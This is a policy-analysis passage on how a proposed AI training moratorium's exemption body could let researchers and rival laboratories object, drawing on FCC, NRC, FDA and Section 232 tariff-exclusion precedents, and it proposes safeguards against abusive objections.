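Almost all of these routes are at the lowest of the four levels of outsider power, sending a tip.

| Route | Who can use it | What must happen next | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| US virus research pause | No outsider, for a particular exception | Nothing | None |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | The authority takes the complaint into account | Tip |
| AI Act, Article 89 | Firms that build on the model | Article 89 does not specify | Tip |
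| AI Act, Article 90 | The scientific panel | The AI Office may investigate | Tip, but hard to ignore |
| SB 53 | Anyone can write to the Attorney General | Nothing | Tip |
| California unfair competition law | People or groups who have lost money or property | A court rules on the claim | Court |

Unlike the EU's internal review of environmental decisions, nothing in the table obliges an authority to re-examine a decision when an outsider raises a serious doubt. Adding that duty would be a fairly small change, because the AI Office can already test a model and demand the documents behind it, so it could look at evidence that outsiders cannot see. If Article 90 said "shall" instead of "may", an alert would force a review. The office would need more than 36 people to handle many such reviews.

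### A rule for researchers

An AI treaty could let researchers complain directly, send their doubts to a scientific panel, or do both. The panel offers more protection, but it might be slow or timid, and a researcher who disagrees with its members should have another route. The right to complain directly needs some limit, because anyone can call themselves a researcher. Requiring a university post would be a poor limit, because it would exclude people like Adler, who left a laboratory and now work independently, and admit professors who know nothing about large models.

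The exemption body could look mainly at the argument, and ask for a second signature to spread the risk and weed out hobby horses:

> Two or more researchers who do not work for the same organisation may request a review of an exemption if they (1) have done technical work in the past five years on AI or on the field in which the exempt model will be used; (2) give a technical reason to doubt the application that another expert could check; and (3) disclose any pay, grants, computing time or special model access they have received from an AI developer in the past two years, or are seeking now. The exemption body shall not reveal their names to the applicant without their consent. No developer may withdraw funding, employment or access because of a request.

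As with NGOs, ties to a laboratory would not disqualify researchers. But if a competitor of the applicant employs or pays them to make the request, the body should treat the request as the competitor's own.

The ban on retaliation would be hard to enforce, because a laboratory can decline to renew a researcher's access without giving a reason, and nobody could prove why. Making researchers less dependent on the laboratories would help more. The fund that pays for the review panel could also buy computing time for researchers. By Scher and colleagues' figures, sixteen H100 chips would finish an experiment of 10^21 FLOP in about 17 hours, so even a modest fund could pay for many such tests.

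## Letting rival firms object, as US licensing does

The suggested rules for NGOs and researchers treat a complaint that a competitor has paid for as the competitor's own, but they do not settle what a competitor may do in its own name. In the drug-discovery case, the rival laboratory may be the only outsider that has trained a similar model, and it would gain the most from a refusal. In the US, the FCC, which licenses broadcasters and satellites, lets rivals object formally, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refuses them a hearing if their only interest is economic.

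### How a petition to deny works

Section 309(d) of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 309(d)) lets a firm ask the FCC to refuse somebody else's licence. After the FCC gives public notice that it has accepted an application, opponents have a fixed period to file a petition to deny. The FCC's *Petitions to deny* (2021), its rule for wireless licences, sets this period at 30 days. The applicant can answer the petition, and the petitioner can reply.

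A petitioner must be a "party in interest", which roughly means someone the licence would harm. The petition must also contain specific facts, and someone with personal knowledge of them must swear to them.

The FCC then applies a two-step test. It first assumes that the sworn facts are true and asks whether they would, on their face, make the licence contrary to the public interest. If so, it considers the rest of the record and asks whether a "substantial and material question of fact" remains. The FCC must hold a hearing if one does, or if for any other reason it cannot find that the licence would serve the public interest. Otherwise it can grant the licence without a hearing, but it must give reasons that address every substantial issue in the petition.

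The applicant normally has to prove its case at a hearing, but under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the FCC decides who must prove what on issues that a petition has raised. An AI treaty should leave out that exception, because the applicant holds nearly all the evidence.

People who cannot meet these conditions can send an informal objection, which requires neither standing nor sworn facts. The FCC may consider the objection, but section 309(d) does not oblige it to answer.

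A petition to deny forces a review, and a petitioner who loses can usually take the case to a federal court. The petition comes before the decision, whereas the EU's internal review comes afterwards. Under a similar rule, an AI project could not start training while the exemption body considered an objection. The disadvantage is that a rival would gain from the delay even if its petition failed. The exemption body would have to publish applications as well as exemptions.

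There seem to be no reliable figures on how often petitions to deny succeed. Outright refusals are probably rare, since the FCC settles most petitions on written filings alone. But counting refusals would miss cases where an objection leads the FCC to attach conditions to a licence.

### Why the courts let rivals appeal

In January 1936 the Telegraph Herald, a newspaper in Dubuque, Iowa, applied to build a radio station. Sanders Brothers ran a station just across the Mississippi and applied to move it into Dubuque. It objected to the newspaper's application, arguing that the town had too little advertising and talent for two stations. Its station was losing money, and more than half of the advertisers the newspaper was counting on had used that station. The FCC approved both applications.

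In *Federal Communications Commission v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the FCC did not have to weigh the harm a competing station would do to Sanders Brothers in itself. Congress had left broadcasting open to competition, and refusing a licence to protect an existing station would in effect give that station a monopoly. Competition mattered only if it affected the public, for example if both stations would fail and leave listeners without adequate service.

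The FCC argued that a firm with no right to protection from competition had no right to appeal either. The justices disagreed because the Act allowed an appeal by anyone "aggrieved or whose interests are adversely affected", and Congress may have thought that only a financially injured rival would care enough to point out the FCC's legal errors. Sanders Brothers could therefore raise any relevant question of law, though it lost its appeal.

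This reasoning suits an AI moratorium well. A firm's financial stake is a reason for the exemption body to hear it, but not to refuse the project. The body could still reasonably take competition into account if exempting one laboratory would lead five others to demand the same.

Sanders Brothers also complained that the FCC had relied on reports in its files that the firm could not inspect. The FCC replied that it had not used them as evidence, and the courts accepted this. An AI exemption body could not give the same answer, because the confidential file would be its main evidence.

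The justices added that a licence gives its holder no property right. Syfert's *Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n v. Sanders Bros. Radio Station*, a page that tracks citations of the case, shows that a federal appeals court quoted this point in 2026. An AI treaty should include a similar provision for exemptions, or firms may claim compensation whenever a review ends one.

### How listeners got the same right

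By the 1960s the FCC recognised two grounds for standing, financial loss and electrical interference. Listeners could write letters but could not become parties. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to US agencies, changed that in *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966).

The case concerned WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi. People had complained since 1955 that it kept black speakers and supporters of racial integration off the air. According to the first complaint, the station cut off a network programme featuring the NAACP's chief lawyer and displayed a sign that read "Sorry, Cable Trouble". When the station applied to renew its licence in 1958, the FCC hesitated because of the complaints but eventually granted the renewal.

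WLBT applied for renewal again in 1964. The United Church of Christ's communications office and two local civil rights leaders filed a petition to deny, supported by a detailed record of a typical week's programmes. The FCC refused them standing because they had no more at stake than any other member of the public. It considered their evidence anyway and concluded that the station's conduct raised serious issues. It then renewed the licence for one year without a hearing, on condition that the station improve.

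The judges ordered a hearing and told the FCC to admit at least one of the petitioners. They doubted that the FCC could represent listeners by itself. The agency admitted that it could not monitor thousands of stations, and years of complaints about WLBT had hardly influenced it. The judges thought it might well have approved the 1964 application routinely if the petitioners had not opposed it at their own expense.

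Rival stations could not do this for them. Some towns had only one station. In others, a broadcaster might prefer a poor competitor to a better one, or stay silent in the hope that others would do the same for it. AI laboratories would also be tempted to stay silent, because if the exemption body interprets "medical technology" generously for one of them, the others can use that interpretation later. A rival's silence is therefore weaker evidence that an exemption is sound than the rival's commercial motives would suggest.

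The FCC also feared that a "host of parties" would overwhelm it. The judges replied that such fears rarely come true, because taking part is expensive. They added that the FCC could write rules to select responsible representatives and combine similar petitions.

The court was scathing about the FCC's one-year renewal of WLBT's license. The station denied any wrongdoing, so the FCC could only hope it would change. Conditions on the renewal could not make up for missing evidence, as in the EU's dispute over lead-based pigments.

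The FCC held the hearing and renewed the licence once more. In 1969 the same court cancelled the renewal, five years after the petition.

The judges thought public participation especially valuable at renewal, since viewers had by then watched the station for three years. A first licence depends more on a forecast, as most AI exemptions would, and the public has nothing to observe before training begins. A rival that has built similar models can help more at that point than users and independent researchers, who can contribute more when an exemption comes up for extension.

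### Amazon's petition against SpaceX

In January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to put up to one million satellites into low orbit as data centres. The FCC published its notice on 4 February. Amazon's satellite internet business, Amazon Leo (2026), filed a petition to deny 30 days later, on 6 March.

Amazon Leo argued that the application was incomplete. It said SpaceX had given technical details for only three of the million proposed satellites, while proposing to use almost every altitude in low orbit. It also said SpaceX had not assessed the risk of collision with operators in similar orbits. Amazon Leo pointed out that 10,000 satellites would remain even if SpaceX could safely dispose of 99 percent of them, as SpaceX said it could. It calculated that launching a million satellites would take more than 220 years at the 2025 worldwide rate.

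SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive its deadlines for launching the satellites. Amazon Leo inferred that SpaceX might want to reserve the orbits without using them, and quoted recent filings in which SpaceX itself had opposed speculative applications.

Amazon Leo had an obvious commercial motive, and complained that SpaceX would become the "gatekeeper to space". But an in-house lawyer swore to the facts in the petition, none of which depended on inside knowledge of SpaceX, and the FCC could check most of them against the application.

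SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) followed ten days later and also answered the public comments. PEER, an environmental NGO, objected in its *Reply to Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to comments* (2026) that SpaceX had misdescribed PEER's letter, which concerned environmental review and had not demanded a refusal.

The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, publicly criticised Amazon while the FCC was still taking comments on SpaceX's application. Via Satellite's *Amazon’s Petition to Deny SpaceX Orbital Data Constellation Draws Criticism* (2026) reports that he told the company to focus on its own launches, which would fall about 1,000 satellites short of a deadline. That shortfall had no bearing on whether SpaceX's application was complete, and Amazon was waiting for the FCC to decide whether to relax the deadline. A laboratory that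 challenged a competitor's AI exemption would probably need exemptions from the same body, so the head of that body should not comment on a pending objection.

On 25 November the FCC approved the satellites despite opposition from Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) reports that the FCC granted part of the application and deferred the rest.

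The FCC granted SpaceX only part of what it had asked for. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX must launch the first satellite by November 2033, half of them by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The FCC also specified six operating altitudes and inclinations. Amazon failed to stop the project, but it had argued for deadlines and defined orbits, and the licence includes both.

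The astronomers and environmental groups did worse because the FCC held that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. No other agency considers astronomy when licensing satellites. If the test for an AI exemption covered only a model's intended use, objections about what else the model could do might fail in the same way.

### SpaceX's objection to an exemption for Amazon

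Amazon's own request to the FCC is a closer parallel to an AI exemption, because Amazon wanted relief from a general rule. The FCC requires satellite operators to launch half of an authorised system within six years, so Amazon needed 1,616 satellites in orbit by 30 July 2026. In January it had launched 180 and expected to reach about 700 by the deadline.

The FCC can waive a rule only if special circumstances justify it and the waiver serves the public interest better than the rule would. It must also explain why. This standard is more demanding than the draft AI treaty's, which only requires the Director-General to deem a project safe.

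SpaceX filed comments in opposition rather than a petition to deny. It accepted that Amazon could keep launching, but wanted the FCC to move the late satellites to a later licensing round, where they would have lower priority in sharing radio frequencies. The FCC's *Kuiper Systems LLC, Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026) gave Amazon a limited waiver on 5 June. Amazon could keep launching, but satellites that missed the deadline would lose their priority until half the system was in orbit, for at most 20 months. Amazon would also forfeit a bond if it missed the deadline.

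The FCC wrote that this approach satisfied SpaceX's objections, although it rejected SpaceX's claim that the late satellites would cause new interference problems. The procedure took about four months, less than half as long as the dispute over SpaceX's satellites.

A self-interested objector thus seems to have helped the FCC find a compromise between refusing the waiver and granting it unconditionally. But the condition also gave SpaceX some of what it wanted commercially. In an AI case, a condition that handicaps the exempt firm may please its rivals without making the model safer. For example, banning the firm from selling the drug-discovery model for a year would not reduce the danger if the model could already write malicious software.

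These companies often object to each other. SatNews (2026) reported that by the end of August SpaceX had also petitioned the FCC to block a Viasat satellite authorisation. When firms object so readily, the regulator can learn very little from an objection alone and has to look at the evidence.

### Why the nuclear regulator keeps rivals out

Envirocare of Utah was the first commercial site that the NRC licensed to dispose of a certain kind of radioactive waste produced elsewhere. In the late 1990s the NRC let two other companies enter the business. One would take about 25,000 tons of waste left over from the Manhattan Project. Envirocare asked for a hearing in both cases, complaining that the NRC had not held the newcomers to the standards it had imposed on Envirocare.

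The Atomic Energy Act entitles any person "whose interest may be affected" to a hearing, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused to count a purely competitive interest. In its decision on one of the newcomers, the NRC reasoned that routine challenges from competitors would more likely frustrate the Act's aims than further them.

In *Envirocare of Utah, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1999), the D.C. Circuit upheld the NRC's refusal to grant a competitor a hearing. Congress had wanted more competition in the nuclear industry, and hearings requested by competitors could protect existing firms from it. The judges also accepted the NRC's fear that rivals would use open-ended allegations to cause delay and divert its staff from safety. Rivals could still petition the NRC in writing or submit arguments in other people's hearings.

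The same court had allowed listeners to take part 33 years earlier, under rather similar wording. The judges distinguished the earlier decisions partly because courts had since begun to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this deference in 2024 but left earlier rulings based on it in place. Jordan (2000) agreed that the NRC should have discretion over its own hearings, but warned that the court's reasoning could expand agency power at the expense of public participation. An AI treaty that gave a right to "interested persons" without defining them would be open to the same dispute, so the treaty should state whether competitors qualify.

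Under its rule, the NRC judges objectors by their motives, even when their allegations concern safety. Envirocare wanted to burden its competitors, but it also alleged that the regulator had lowered its standards, and a firm that has been through the same licensing process is well placed to notice such a change. The NRC could perhaps do without this information because neighbours of nuclear sites can seek a hearing over a risk to their health. An AI training run has no comparable neighbours, and few people outside the industry could assess it.

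### What the rival laboratory could do

Under the nuclear rule, the rival laboratory could write to the exemption body about the drug-discovery model but could not get a hearing, however good its evidence. Under the FCC's rule, whether it got a hearing would depend on the content of its objection.

| The rival's objection | What would happen under the FCC's test |
|---|---|
| "The exempt model will take our customers" | It would fail at the first step, because lost business is not a harm to the public |
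| "The application does not describe the training data" | The exemption body would check, and could return the application as incomplete |
| "We built a model that does the same job with a tenth of the computation" | It would pass the first step if the exemption test required a narrow model, and lead to a hearing if the file left real doubt |
| "You made us meet stricter conditions for a similar model" | The exemption body would have to explain the difference |

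The third objection is the most useful and the hardest to make. The rival's engineers can swear to what their own model needed, but they have no first-hand knowledge of the applicant's. They would also have to reveal how they trained their model, which the rival would not want to publish and the moratorium's supporters would not want to spread. The exemption body should therefore accept technical evidence in confidence and publish only enough for the applicant to reply.

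The first step of the FCC's test would matter a great deal if rivals objected indiscriminately. In the invented example of 100 exemptions, internal checks left 96 in force, of which 6 were wrong. Suppose the rival objects to all 30 that compete with its own products, and 2 of those are wrong. Its objections are no better at finding errors than a random audit. But if the first step removes 24 of the 28 unfounded objections and keeps both well-founded ones, the panel examines only 6 cases and finds both errors. A random audit of 6 exemptions would find 0.4 errors on average.

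These numbers are optimistic, because a skilled lawyer can make a weak objection look specific. An oath also does little to deter false claims unless someone can punish them, and an international body has no perjury law of its own. Some rivals may file objections hoping to be paid to withdraw them.

Excluded rivals would still lobby governments privately or find an NGO to complain for them. A formal objection at least carries the rival's name and gives the applicant a chance to answer. The case for exclusion would be stronger if the exemption body had plenty of expert staff who had never worked for the applicant, but it will probably have to recruit from the same few laboratories.

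On balance, a moratorium should let rivals object, with a rule closer to the FCC's than to the NRC's:

> A firm that develops AI models may object to another firm's application within 30 days of its publication if it (1) identifies the part of the exemption test that the project fails; (2) gives specific facts that, if true, would show this; and (3) has a named person with first-hand knowledge swear to those facts. The exemption body must answer every substantial point. If a material fact remains in doubt, the review panel must examine the training plan, the data and any test results, and the applicant must prove its case. Neither the exemption body nor the panel may give any weight to the objector's loss of business.

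The 30 days would run before training starts, so they would cause little delay to a sound project if the applicant filed early. The rival firm should also be able to request a review after the exemption body grants the exemption, but only on facts it could not have known during those 30 days. Otherwise it could hold back its best evidence until the applicant had paid for the computing time.

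## Limiting misuse by rival firms

The suggested rule would require rival laboratories to swear to specific facts about how a project fails the exemption test. A rival with good lawyers could do that even if its main aim were to delay a competitor. American firms have had similar opportunities to obstruct competitors in drug approval, tariff policy and broadcasting, so there is a long record of how they behave and which safeguards restrain them.

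### Petitions against generic drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a generic, a cheaper copy of a brand-name drug, before anyone can sell it in the United States. Anyone may file a citizen petition asking the FDA to take or refrain from an action, such as approving a particular generic. Brand-name companies filed 68 percent of petitions between 2001 and 2010, and more than three quarters of theirs targeted generics. The FDA denied 81 percent of petitions in that decade.

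A company can profit from an unsuccessful petition if it delays a generic competitor's approval. According to *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017), even a few months' delay can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The study also found that companies tended to file late, as a last attempt to hold off competition. A company that believed a generic was unsafe would have little reason to wait. Some late petitions may still be filed in good faith, because the FDA keeps pending applications confidential and a company may not learn of a problem until approval is close.

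Carrier and Minniti report in *Citizen Petitions* that 92 percent of petitions against pending generics between 2011 and 2015 were denied. *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* cites this figure in describing how drug companies have turned a procedure for raising safety concerns into a business strategy.

The FDA's own figures for those years look less damning. It denied 69 percent of such petitions outright and granted 25 percent in part. The two counts probably differ mainly in how they treat mixed results, since a petition counts as partly granted even if the company wins only one minor point out of several.

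### The 2007 rules

Congress tried to curb these petitions in 2007 with section 505(q) of the drug law. The FDA may no longer delay a generic because of a petition unless it finds the delay necessary to protect public health. It must consider the petition separately from the application and answer it within 150 days (180 until 2012). It cannot extend the deadline, even if the petitioner agrees.

Petitioners must certify, under penalty of perjury, that they have included the unfavourable information they know of. They must also state when they learned the facts they rely on and who is paying them to file.

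The FDA can deny a petition immediately if its primary purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face. Both conditions must hold, which limits this power because a drug company can nearly always find a question that looks valid at first sight.

The FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* gives the outcomes of all 265 petitions the agency resolved under section 505(q) up to September 2023.

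| Fiscal years | Resolved per year | Denied | Granted in part | Granted in full | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 19 | 62 | 26 | 7 | 2 |
| 2013–2018 | 22 | 98 | 28 | 3 | 5 |
| 2019–2023 | 7 | 29 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Companies kept filing petitions for a decade after the 2007 rules. Filings fell only around the time the FDA issued new guidance, in draft in October 2018 and in final form in September 2019. The guidance lists signs that a petitioner mainly wants delay, such as filing long after learning the facts or raising issues in a series of petitions. The FDA said it would refer such cases to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and identify them in its annual reports to Congress. The FDA thinks the guidance may explain part of the fall but is not sure the fall will last.

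In fiscal 2023, the latest year on the FDA's list, *Annual CDER Reports to Congress*, the agency approved 841 applications of the relevant kinds and received four petitions, none of which delayed an approval. Delays were already rare when companies still filed petitions often. According to a correction on the same list, petitions delayed no approvals in fiscal 2017, though one had delayed an application by 28 days the year before.

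These figures include only delays that the FDA attributes to a petition. Even so, separating petitions from approvals seems to have limited the harm well before it discouraged anyone from filing. The certification and the FDA's power to deny petitions immediately did not stop them.

Because of the deadline, the FDA must put section 505(q) petitions ahead of others that may raise more important health concerns, and it has met the deadline partly by moving staff from other work. An AI exemption body would create the same problem if it guaranteed rival firms a fast answer and left NGOs and researchers to wait.

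About a quarter of the 265 petitions succeeded at least in part. Some of the points they won were probably minor, but a ban on petitions from competitors would have blocked the important ones too.

### ViroPharma's 43 filings

The best-known attempt to punish a petitioner, ViroPharma, failed. The company sold Vancocin, an antibiotic for a dangerous bowel infection. From 2006 it sent the FDA 43 filings and brought three court cases to oppose generic versions. The FDA rejected its arguments in April 2012 and approved the first generics.

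The FTC sued in 2017, after another drug company, Shire, had bought ViroPharma. The agency alleged that the filings were a sham intended to keep competitors out. In 2019, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. The law the FTC relied on let it go to court only against a firm that was breaking the law or about to, and ViroPharma had stopped filing five years before the suit. The court did not decide whether the filings were illegal.

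The FTC might have won if it had sued in time, or under another law. But it would still have had to overcome American law's strong protection for petitions to the government. The FDA's threat to refer abusive petitioners to the FTC therefore depends on a slow and uncertain second step. An AI treaty would work better if it let the review panel impose modest sanctions itself.

### Objections to tariff exclusions

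In March 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 percent on imported steel and 10 percent on imported aluminium under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which concerns threats to national security. An American firm could ask the Commerce Department to exclude a product from the tariff if domestic producers could not make enough of it or make it well enough. Domestic producers could object that they could supply it within eight weeks.

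A tariff exclusion resembles an AI exemption more closely than a drug approval does, because it lifted a general restriction for a named applicant. But the objectors were usually companies that wanted to sell metal to the applicant and benefited from the tariff on imports, rather than its direct competitors.

Commerce planned for 4,500 requests and 1,500 objections, but firms had filed over 100,000 requests and some 30,000 objections by late 2019, according to *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Five companies filed about half of the steel objections, and five filed 87 percent of the aluminium objections.

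| Product | Approved when a producer objected | Approved when nobody objected |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 18% of 13,862 requests | 86% of 53,648 requests |
| Aluminium | 53% of 1,009 requests | 93% of 7,893 requests |

If nobody objected to a request, Commerce assumed that no American producer could supply the product. It then refused it only for other reasons, typically an error such as a wrong customs code.

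An objection sharply reduced the chance of approval. Even a sound procedure would produce some of this difference in approval rates, since producers would object to requests for metal they make, but it would also have tested their claims.

### Claims that nobody checked

Commerce officials told GAO that they relied solely on what the two sides had written in their forms. They did not check whether an applicant needed the quantity it asked for or whether an objector could supply it. Both sides had to certify their statements, and a wilful lie was a crime.

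The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021) suggests that this threat gave applicants little protection. The auditors examined 115 decisions on requests with objections, 100 of them chosen at random. In 47 cases, officials recommended refusal even though the objector had omitted required information or answered incompletely. In 37, it was unclear whether the objector could deliver in time.

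One objector said it could supply a product and then, according to the applicant, ignored requests for a price. A buyer of tinplate said it had paid more than $40 million in tariffs because officials accepted that an objector could supply the metal, although the objector's product was still in trials. A third applicant produced emails in which the objector admitted it could not meet the technical specifications for a type of pipe. Officials recommended refusal anyway and did not record why.

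In the most revealing case, officials recommended approval because they had overlooked two objections. Based on the other cases, the auditors thought the officials would have recommended refusal if they had noticed them. Officials seem to have given more weight to the existence of an objection than to its content.

Secrecy made objections harder to answer. In 66 of the 115 cases, the objector said it had relevant confidential information but gave no public summary, and Commerce refused all 66 requests. The department's technical experts could not clear up doubts because department policy barred them from contacting either side.

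Even a failed objection delayed the applicant. Requests with objections took an average of 270 days, against a target of 106, and an exclusion usually lasted only a year. An importer that eventually won could claim a refund, but it had to pay the tariff in the meantime.

Applicants also took advantage of the lack of checks. GAO later examined whether they needed the exclusions they had requested. Crowell & Moring's *GAO Report on Section 232 Exclusions Signals Increased Enforcement* (2023) reports that importers used 29 percent of the steel exclusions and 38 percent of the aluminium ones. They imported 9 percent of the quantity that Commerce had approved. Commerce had approved nearly 207,000 exclusions by September 2021, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *GAO finds Flaws in 232 Tariff Exclusions*.

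Some importers may have changed their plans, but importers lost nothing by asking for too much. An AI developer would have the same reason to request more FLOP than its project needed. A rival that had built a similar model could point out the excess, which is a good reason to keep hearing from rivals despite the objectors' record on steel.

GAO found in a follow-up review that Commerce had reduced its backlog, though some decisions were still slow. Applicants could sue over refusals. Leibowitz (2020), in *Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs*, counted three such lawsuits that had ended in settlements.

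### Capture by applicants and capture by objectors

People usually think of capture as an agency doing favours for applicants. Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, found signs of this in the US Trade Representative's decisions on exclusions from a separate set of tariffs on Chinese goods.

The office granted 14.6 percent of the roughly 7,000 exclusion requests in the study. A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's donations to Republicans, who held the presidency, raised its chance of approval by 3.9 percentage points, while the same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.4 points. The stock market's reaction suggested that an exclusion was worth about $51 million to the median firm.

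Yale economist Yan (2025) views lobbying over the same tariffs more favorably. In Yan's model, firms lobby to inform the regulator about the effects of an exclusion, which reduces the tariffs' total cost to society by roughly 18 percent. Firms may well have provided useful information, but that does not easily explain why donating to Democrats hurt an application's chances.

Fotak and colleagues then ran a similar test on 14,671 steel and aluminium requests and found no link between political spending and approval. Among requests from June 2019 to January 2021, applicants that lobbied were less likely to succeed than those that did not. They had expected less political influence in this programme because Commerce published the requests, invited comments and was monitored by an inspector general. That explanation is plausible, but the two programmes also differed in other ways. Commerce approved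 89 percent of the requests in the steel and aluminium sample, so applicants may have had less need of political help.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019) reports that officials reconsidered several approved tariff exemptions at an objector's request, although the rules allowed no appeals. The auditors found no evidence that officials reversed any of the approvals.

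Within days of hearing from an objector, officials also changed a criterion for accepting requests in a way that was likely to lead to more rejections. The auditors found no sign that other firms had a chance to comment. They examined more than 100 meetings and telephone calls with interested parties, and none had an official record of the discussion.

This evidence supports the complaint that the process favoured objectors, though it doesn't prove that they used money or intimidation to get their way. Shalal, a Reuters reporter, quotes Representative Jackie Walorski as saying the administration had "a thumb on the scale favoring objectors."

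The same programme could therefore resist pressure from applicants and still be too close to objectors. An AI exemption body would have to record its contacts with both.

Laboratories that object to one project will apply for exemptions for others, and an exemption body that is used to pleasing them may find it hard to refuse their applications. Capture by objectors could therefore lead to more exemptions, even though someone who fears superintelligence might prefer it because it stops projects instead of permitting them.

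### How the exclusions ended

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ended the exclusion process. According to Steptoe's *Overview of the Proclamations Adjusting Tariffs on Imports of Steel and Aluminum*, Commerce could no longer issue or renew exclusions, and existing ones would last until they expired or the importer had used up the approved quantity. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Section 232 Steel Tariff Exemptions Revoked by Presidential Proclamation* quotes the official reason, that exclusions for so many imports had undermined the purpose of the tariffs.

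The president also ended general exclusions, which were open to every importer of a given product. Kelley Drye's *President Trump Reimposes and Expands Tariffs on Steel and Aluminum Imports* explains that Commerce created them in December 2020 for products that had drawn no objections from domestic producers. Commerce later revised the criteria to focus on the substance of objections. An AI exemption body would need to make the same change if it exempted a whole class of projects because no rival had objected.

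Importers got no new exclusion process. Instead, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that ran the old one, set up a procedure for adding products to the tariffs. Domestic producers and trade associations can request these additions, according to Mondaq's *Trump Expands National Security Tariffs on Steel and Aluminum Products*.

By July 2026 the tariffs were generally 50 percent on products made mainly of steel, aluminium or copper and 25 percent on goods derived from them (Hawkins, 2026, *Commerce Department weighing more copper tariffs*). The Commerce Department was planning a similar procedure for extending the copper tariffs. In August it began seeking comments on 14 more groups of products, including brass instruments and fire extinguishers (설, 2026, *트럼프, 금속 파생 제품까지 관세 확대⋯14개 품목 추가 검토*).

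Domestic producers used to contest exclusions one at a time, but can now ask for wider restrictions instead. A laboratory under a moratorium could similarly propose, for example, a lower FLOP limit for a technique that only its competitor uses. Safeguards that apply only to objections would not cover such proposals, so a firm that asks the exemption body to tighten a general rule should also have to disclose what it stands to gain.

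### Paying a rival to go away

An applicant in a hurry may pay a rival to drop its objection, so a rival that expects payment has a reason to object even to a sound project. The FCC directly addresses this problem in its rules on petitions to deny broadcast licences.

Under section 73.3588 of those rules, a petitioner who wants to withdraw must ask for the FCC's approval and submit any written agreement with the applicant. The petitioner must also swear that they have received no more than the "legitimate and prudent expenses" of the petition, and itemise them. A companion rule applies the same cap to anyone who threatens to file a petition and then accepts money not to, so the two sides can still settle but the objector should not profit.

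It is hard to tell how well the cap works, because a successful secret payment leaves no record. Companies that do a lot of business with each other can also hide a payment in the price of something else. AI laboratories buy computing power from their competitors, for example, and a discount on a large contract could be worth far more than any legal bill.

The FCC can also act against people who file petitions to cause delay or harm. The objector in the FCC's *In re Application of Nationwide Communications, Inc* (1998) was Vincent Hoffart, who had lost his job with a group of radio stations in the late 1970s. He contested the stations' licence renewals for about 20 years, even after the stations changed owners. In 1982 he also hoped to win the licence for a station that would replace one of them, so he was a would-be competitor as well as an aggrieved former employee.

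The FCC told its staff to dismiss any further abusive filings from Hoffart and warned that it might require him to get permission before filing anything else. It also said that it considers sanctions only in egregious cases, because it wants people to feel free to take part. This restraint is sensible. Hoffart was an easy case because he kept repeating arguments that the FCC and the courts had already rejected. A company that raised a new and specific point each time would be much harder to sanction.

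### Safeguards for AI exemptions

To compare penalties with limits on delay, suppose that delaying the drug-discovery model by a month is worth $50 million to the rival laboratory. An objection costs $500,000 to prepare and has a 10 percent chance of causing that delay. The rival can expect to gain $5 million from objecting, or $4.5 million after costs.

If the review panel recognises one in four abusive objections, a fine would have to exceed $18 million to make such objections unprofitable. But if an objection cannot extend the 30-day wait that applies to every applicant, a rival gains nothing from delay, and nobody has to prove its motives.

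A fixed timetable should therefore be the main safeguard, as it seems to have been at the FDA. The panel would sometimes need longer, but it should be able to extend the wait only after finding that the evidence raises real doubt about whether a model is narrow, much as the FDA can delay a generic drug only to protect public health.

Disclosure takes little effort and would help the panel know where to be careful. A rival should name its competing products, any exemptions it holds or wants, and anyone who has paid for the objection. The last requirement would also deal with firms that pay each other to object, just as the rule for NGOs deals with front groups. The exemption body should publish a list of its meetings and calls with rivals and applicants, with the subjects discussed, so that no firm can quietly get a criterion changed.

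A certification like the FDA's would be useful because it covers unfavourable facts. A rival that swore its own model did the same job with a tenth of the computation would also have to disclose if that model was much less accurate. It would have to say when it learned the relevant facts, which would help the panel spot objections that a firm had held back until the most damaging moment. The steel exclusions suggest that certification does little unless somebody checks the claims, so the panel should be able to question the rival's engineers and inspect the test results they rely on.

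The FCC's cap on payments is worth copying. The panel should also continue to examine a serious objection after the rival withdraws it, because a settlement between two firms does not resolve a doubt about a model's abilities. The applicant would then have much less reason to pay for a withdrawal. If the applicant instead persuades the rival by changing the project, perhaps by removing computer code from the training data, the panel should make that change a condition of the exemption.

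Sanctions for abusive objections should be quick and fairly mild. The panel could publish a finding of abuse and require a repeat offender to seek permission before objecting again. Barring offenders from receiving exemptions would be a stronger deterrent, but it would also let the exemption body punish firms for criticising its decisions.

The rival should be a source of evidence, not a party to the case. It would receive a reasoned answer but would not see the applicant's file, take part in hearings or help set the conditions. The FCC gives rivals a larger role, since a successful petition can make the rival a party to a hearing. In AI, party status might let one laboratory learn how another trains its models and then bargain over the outcome of the case.

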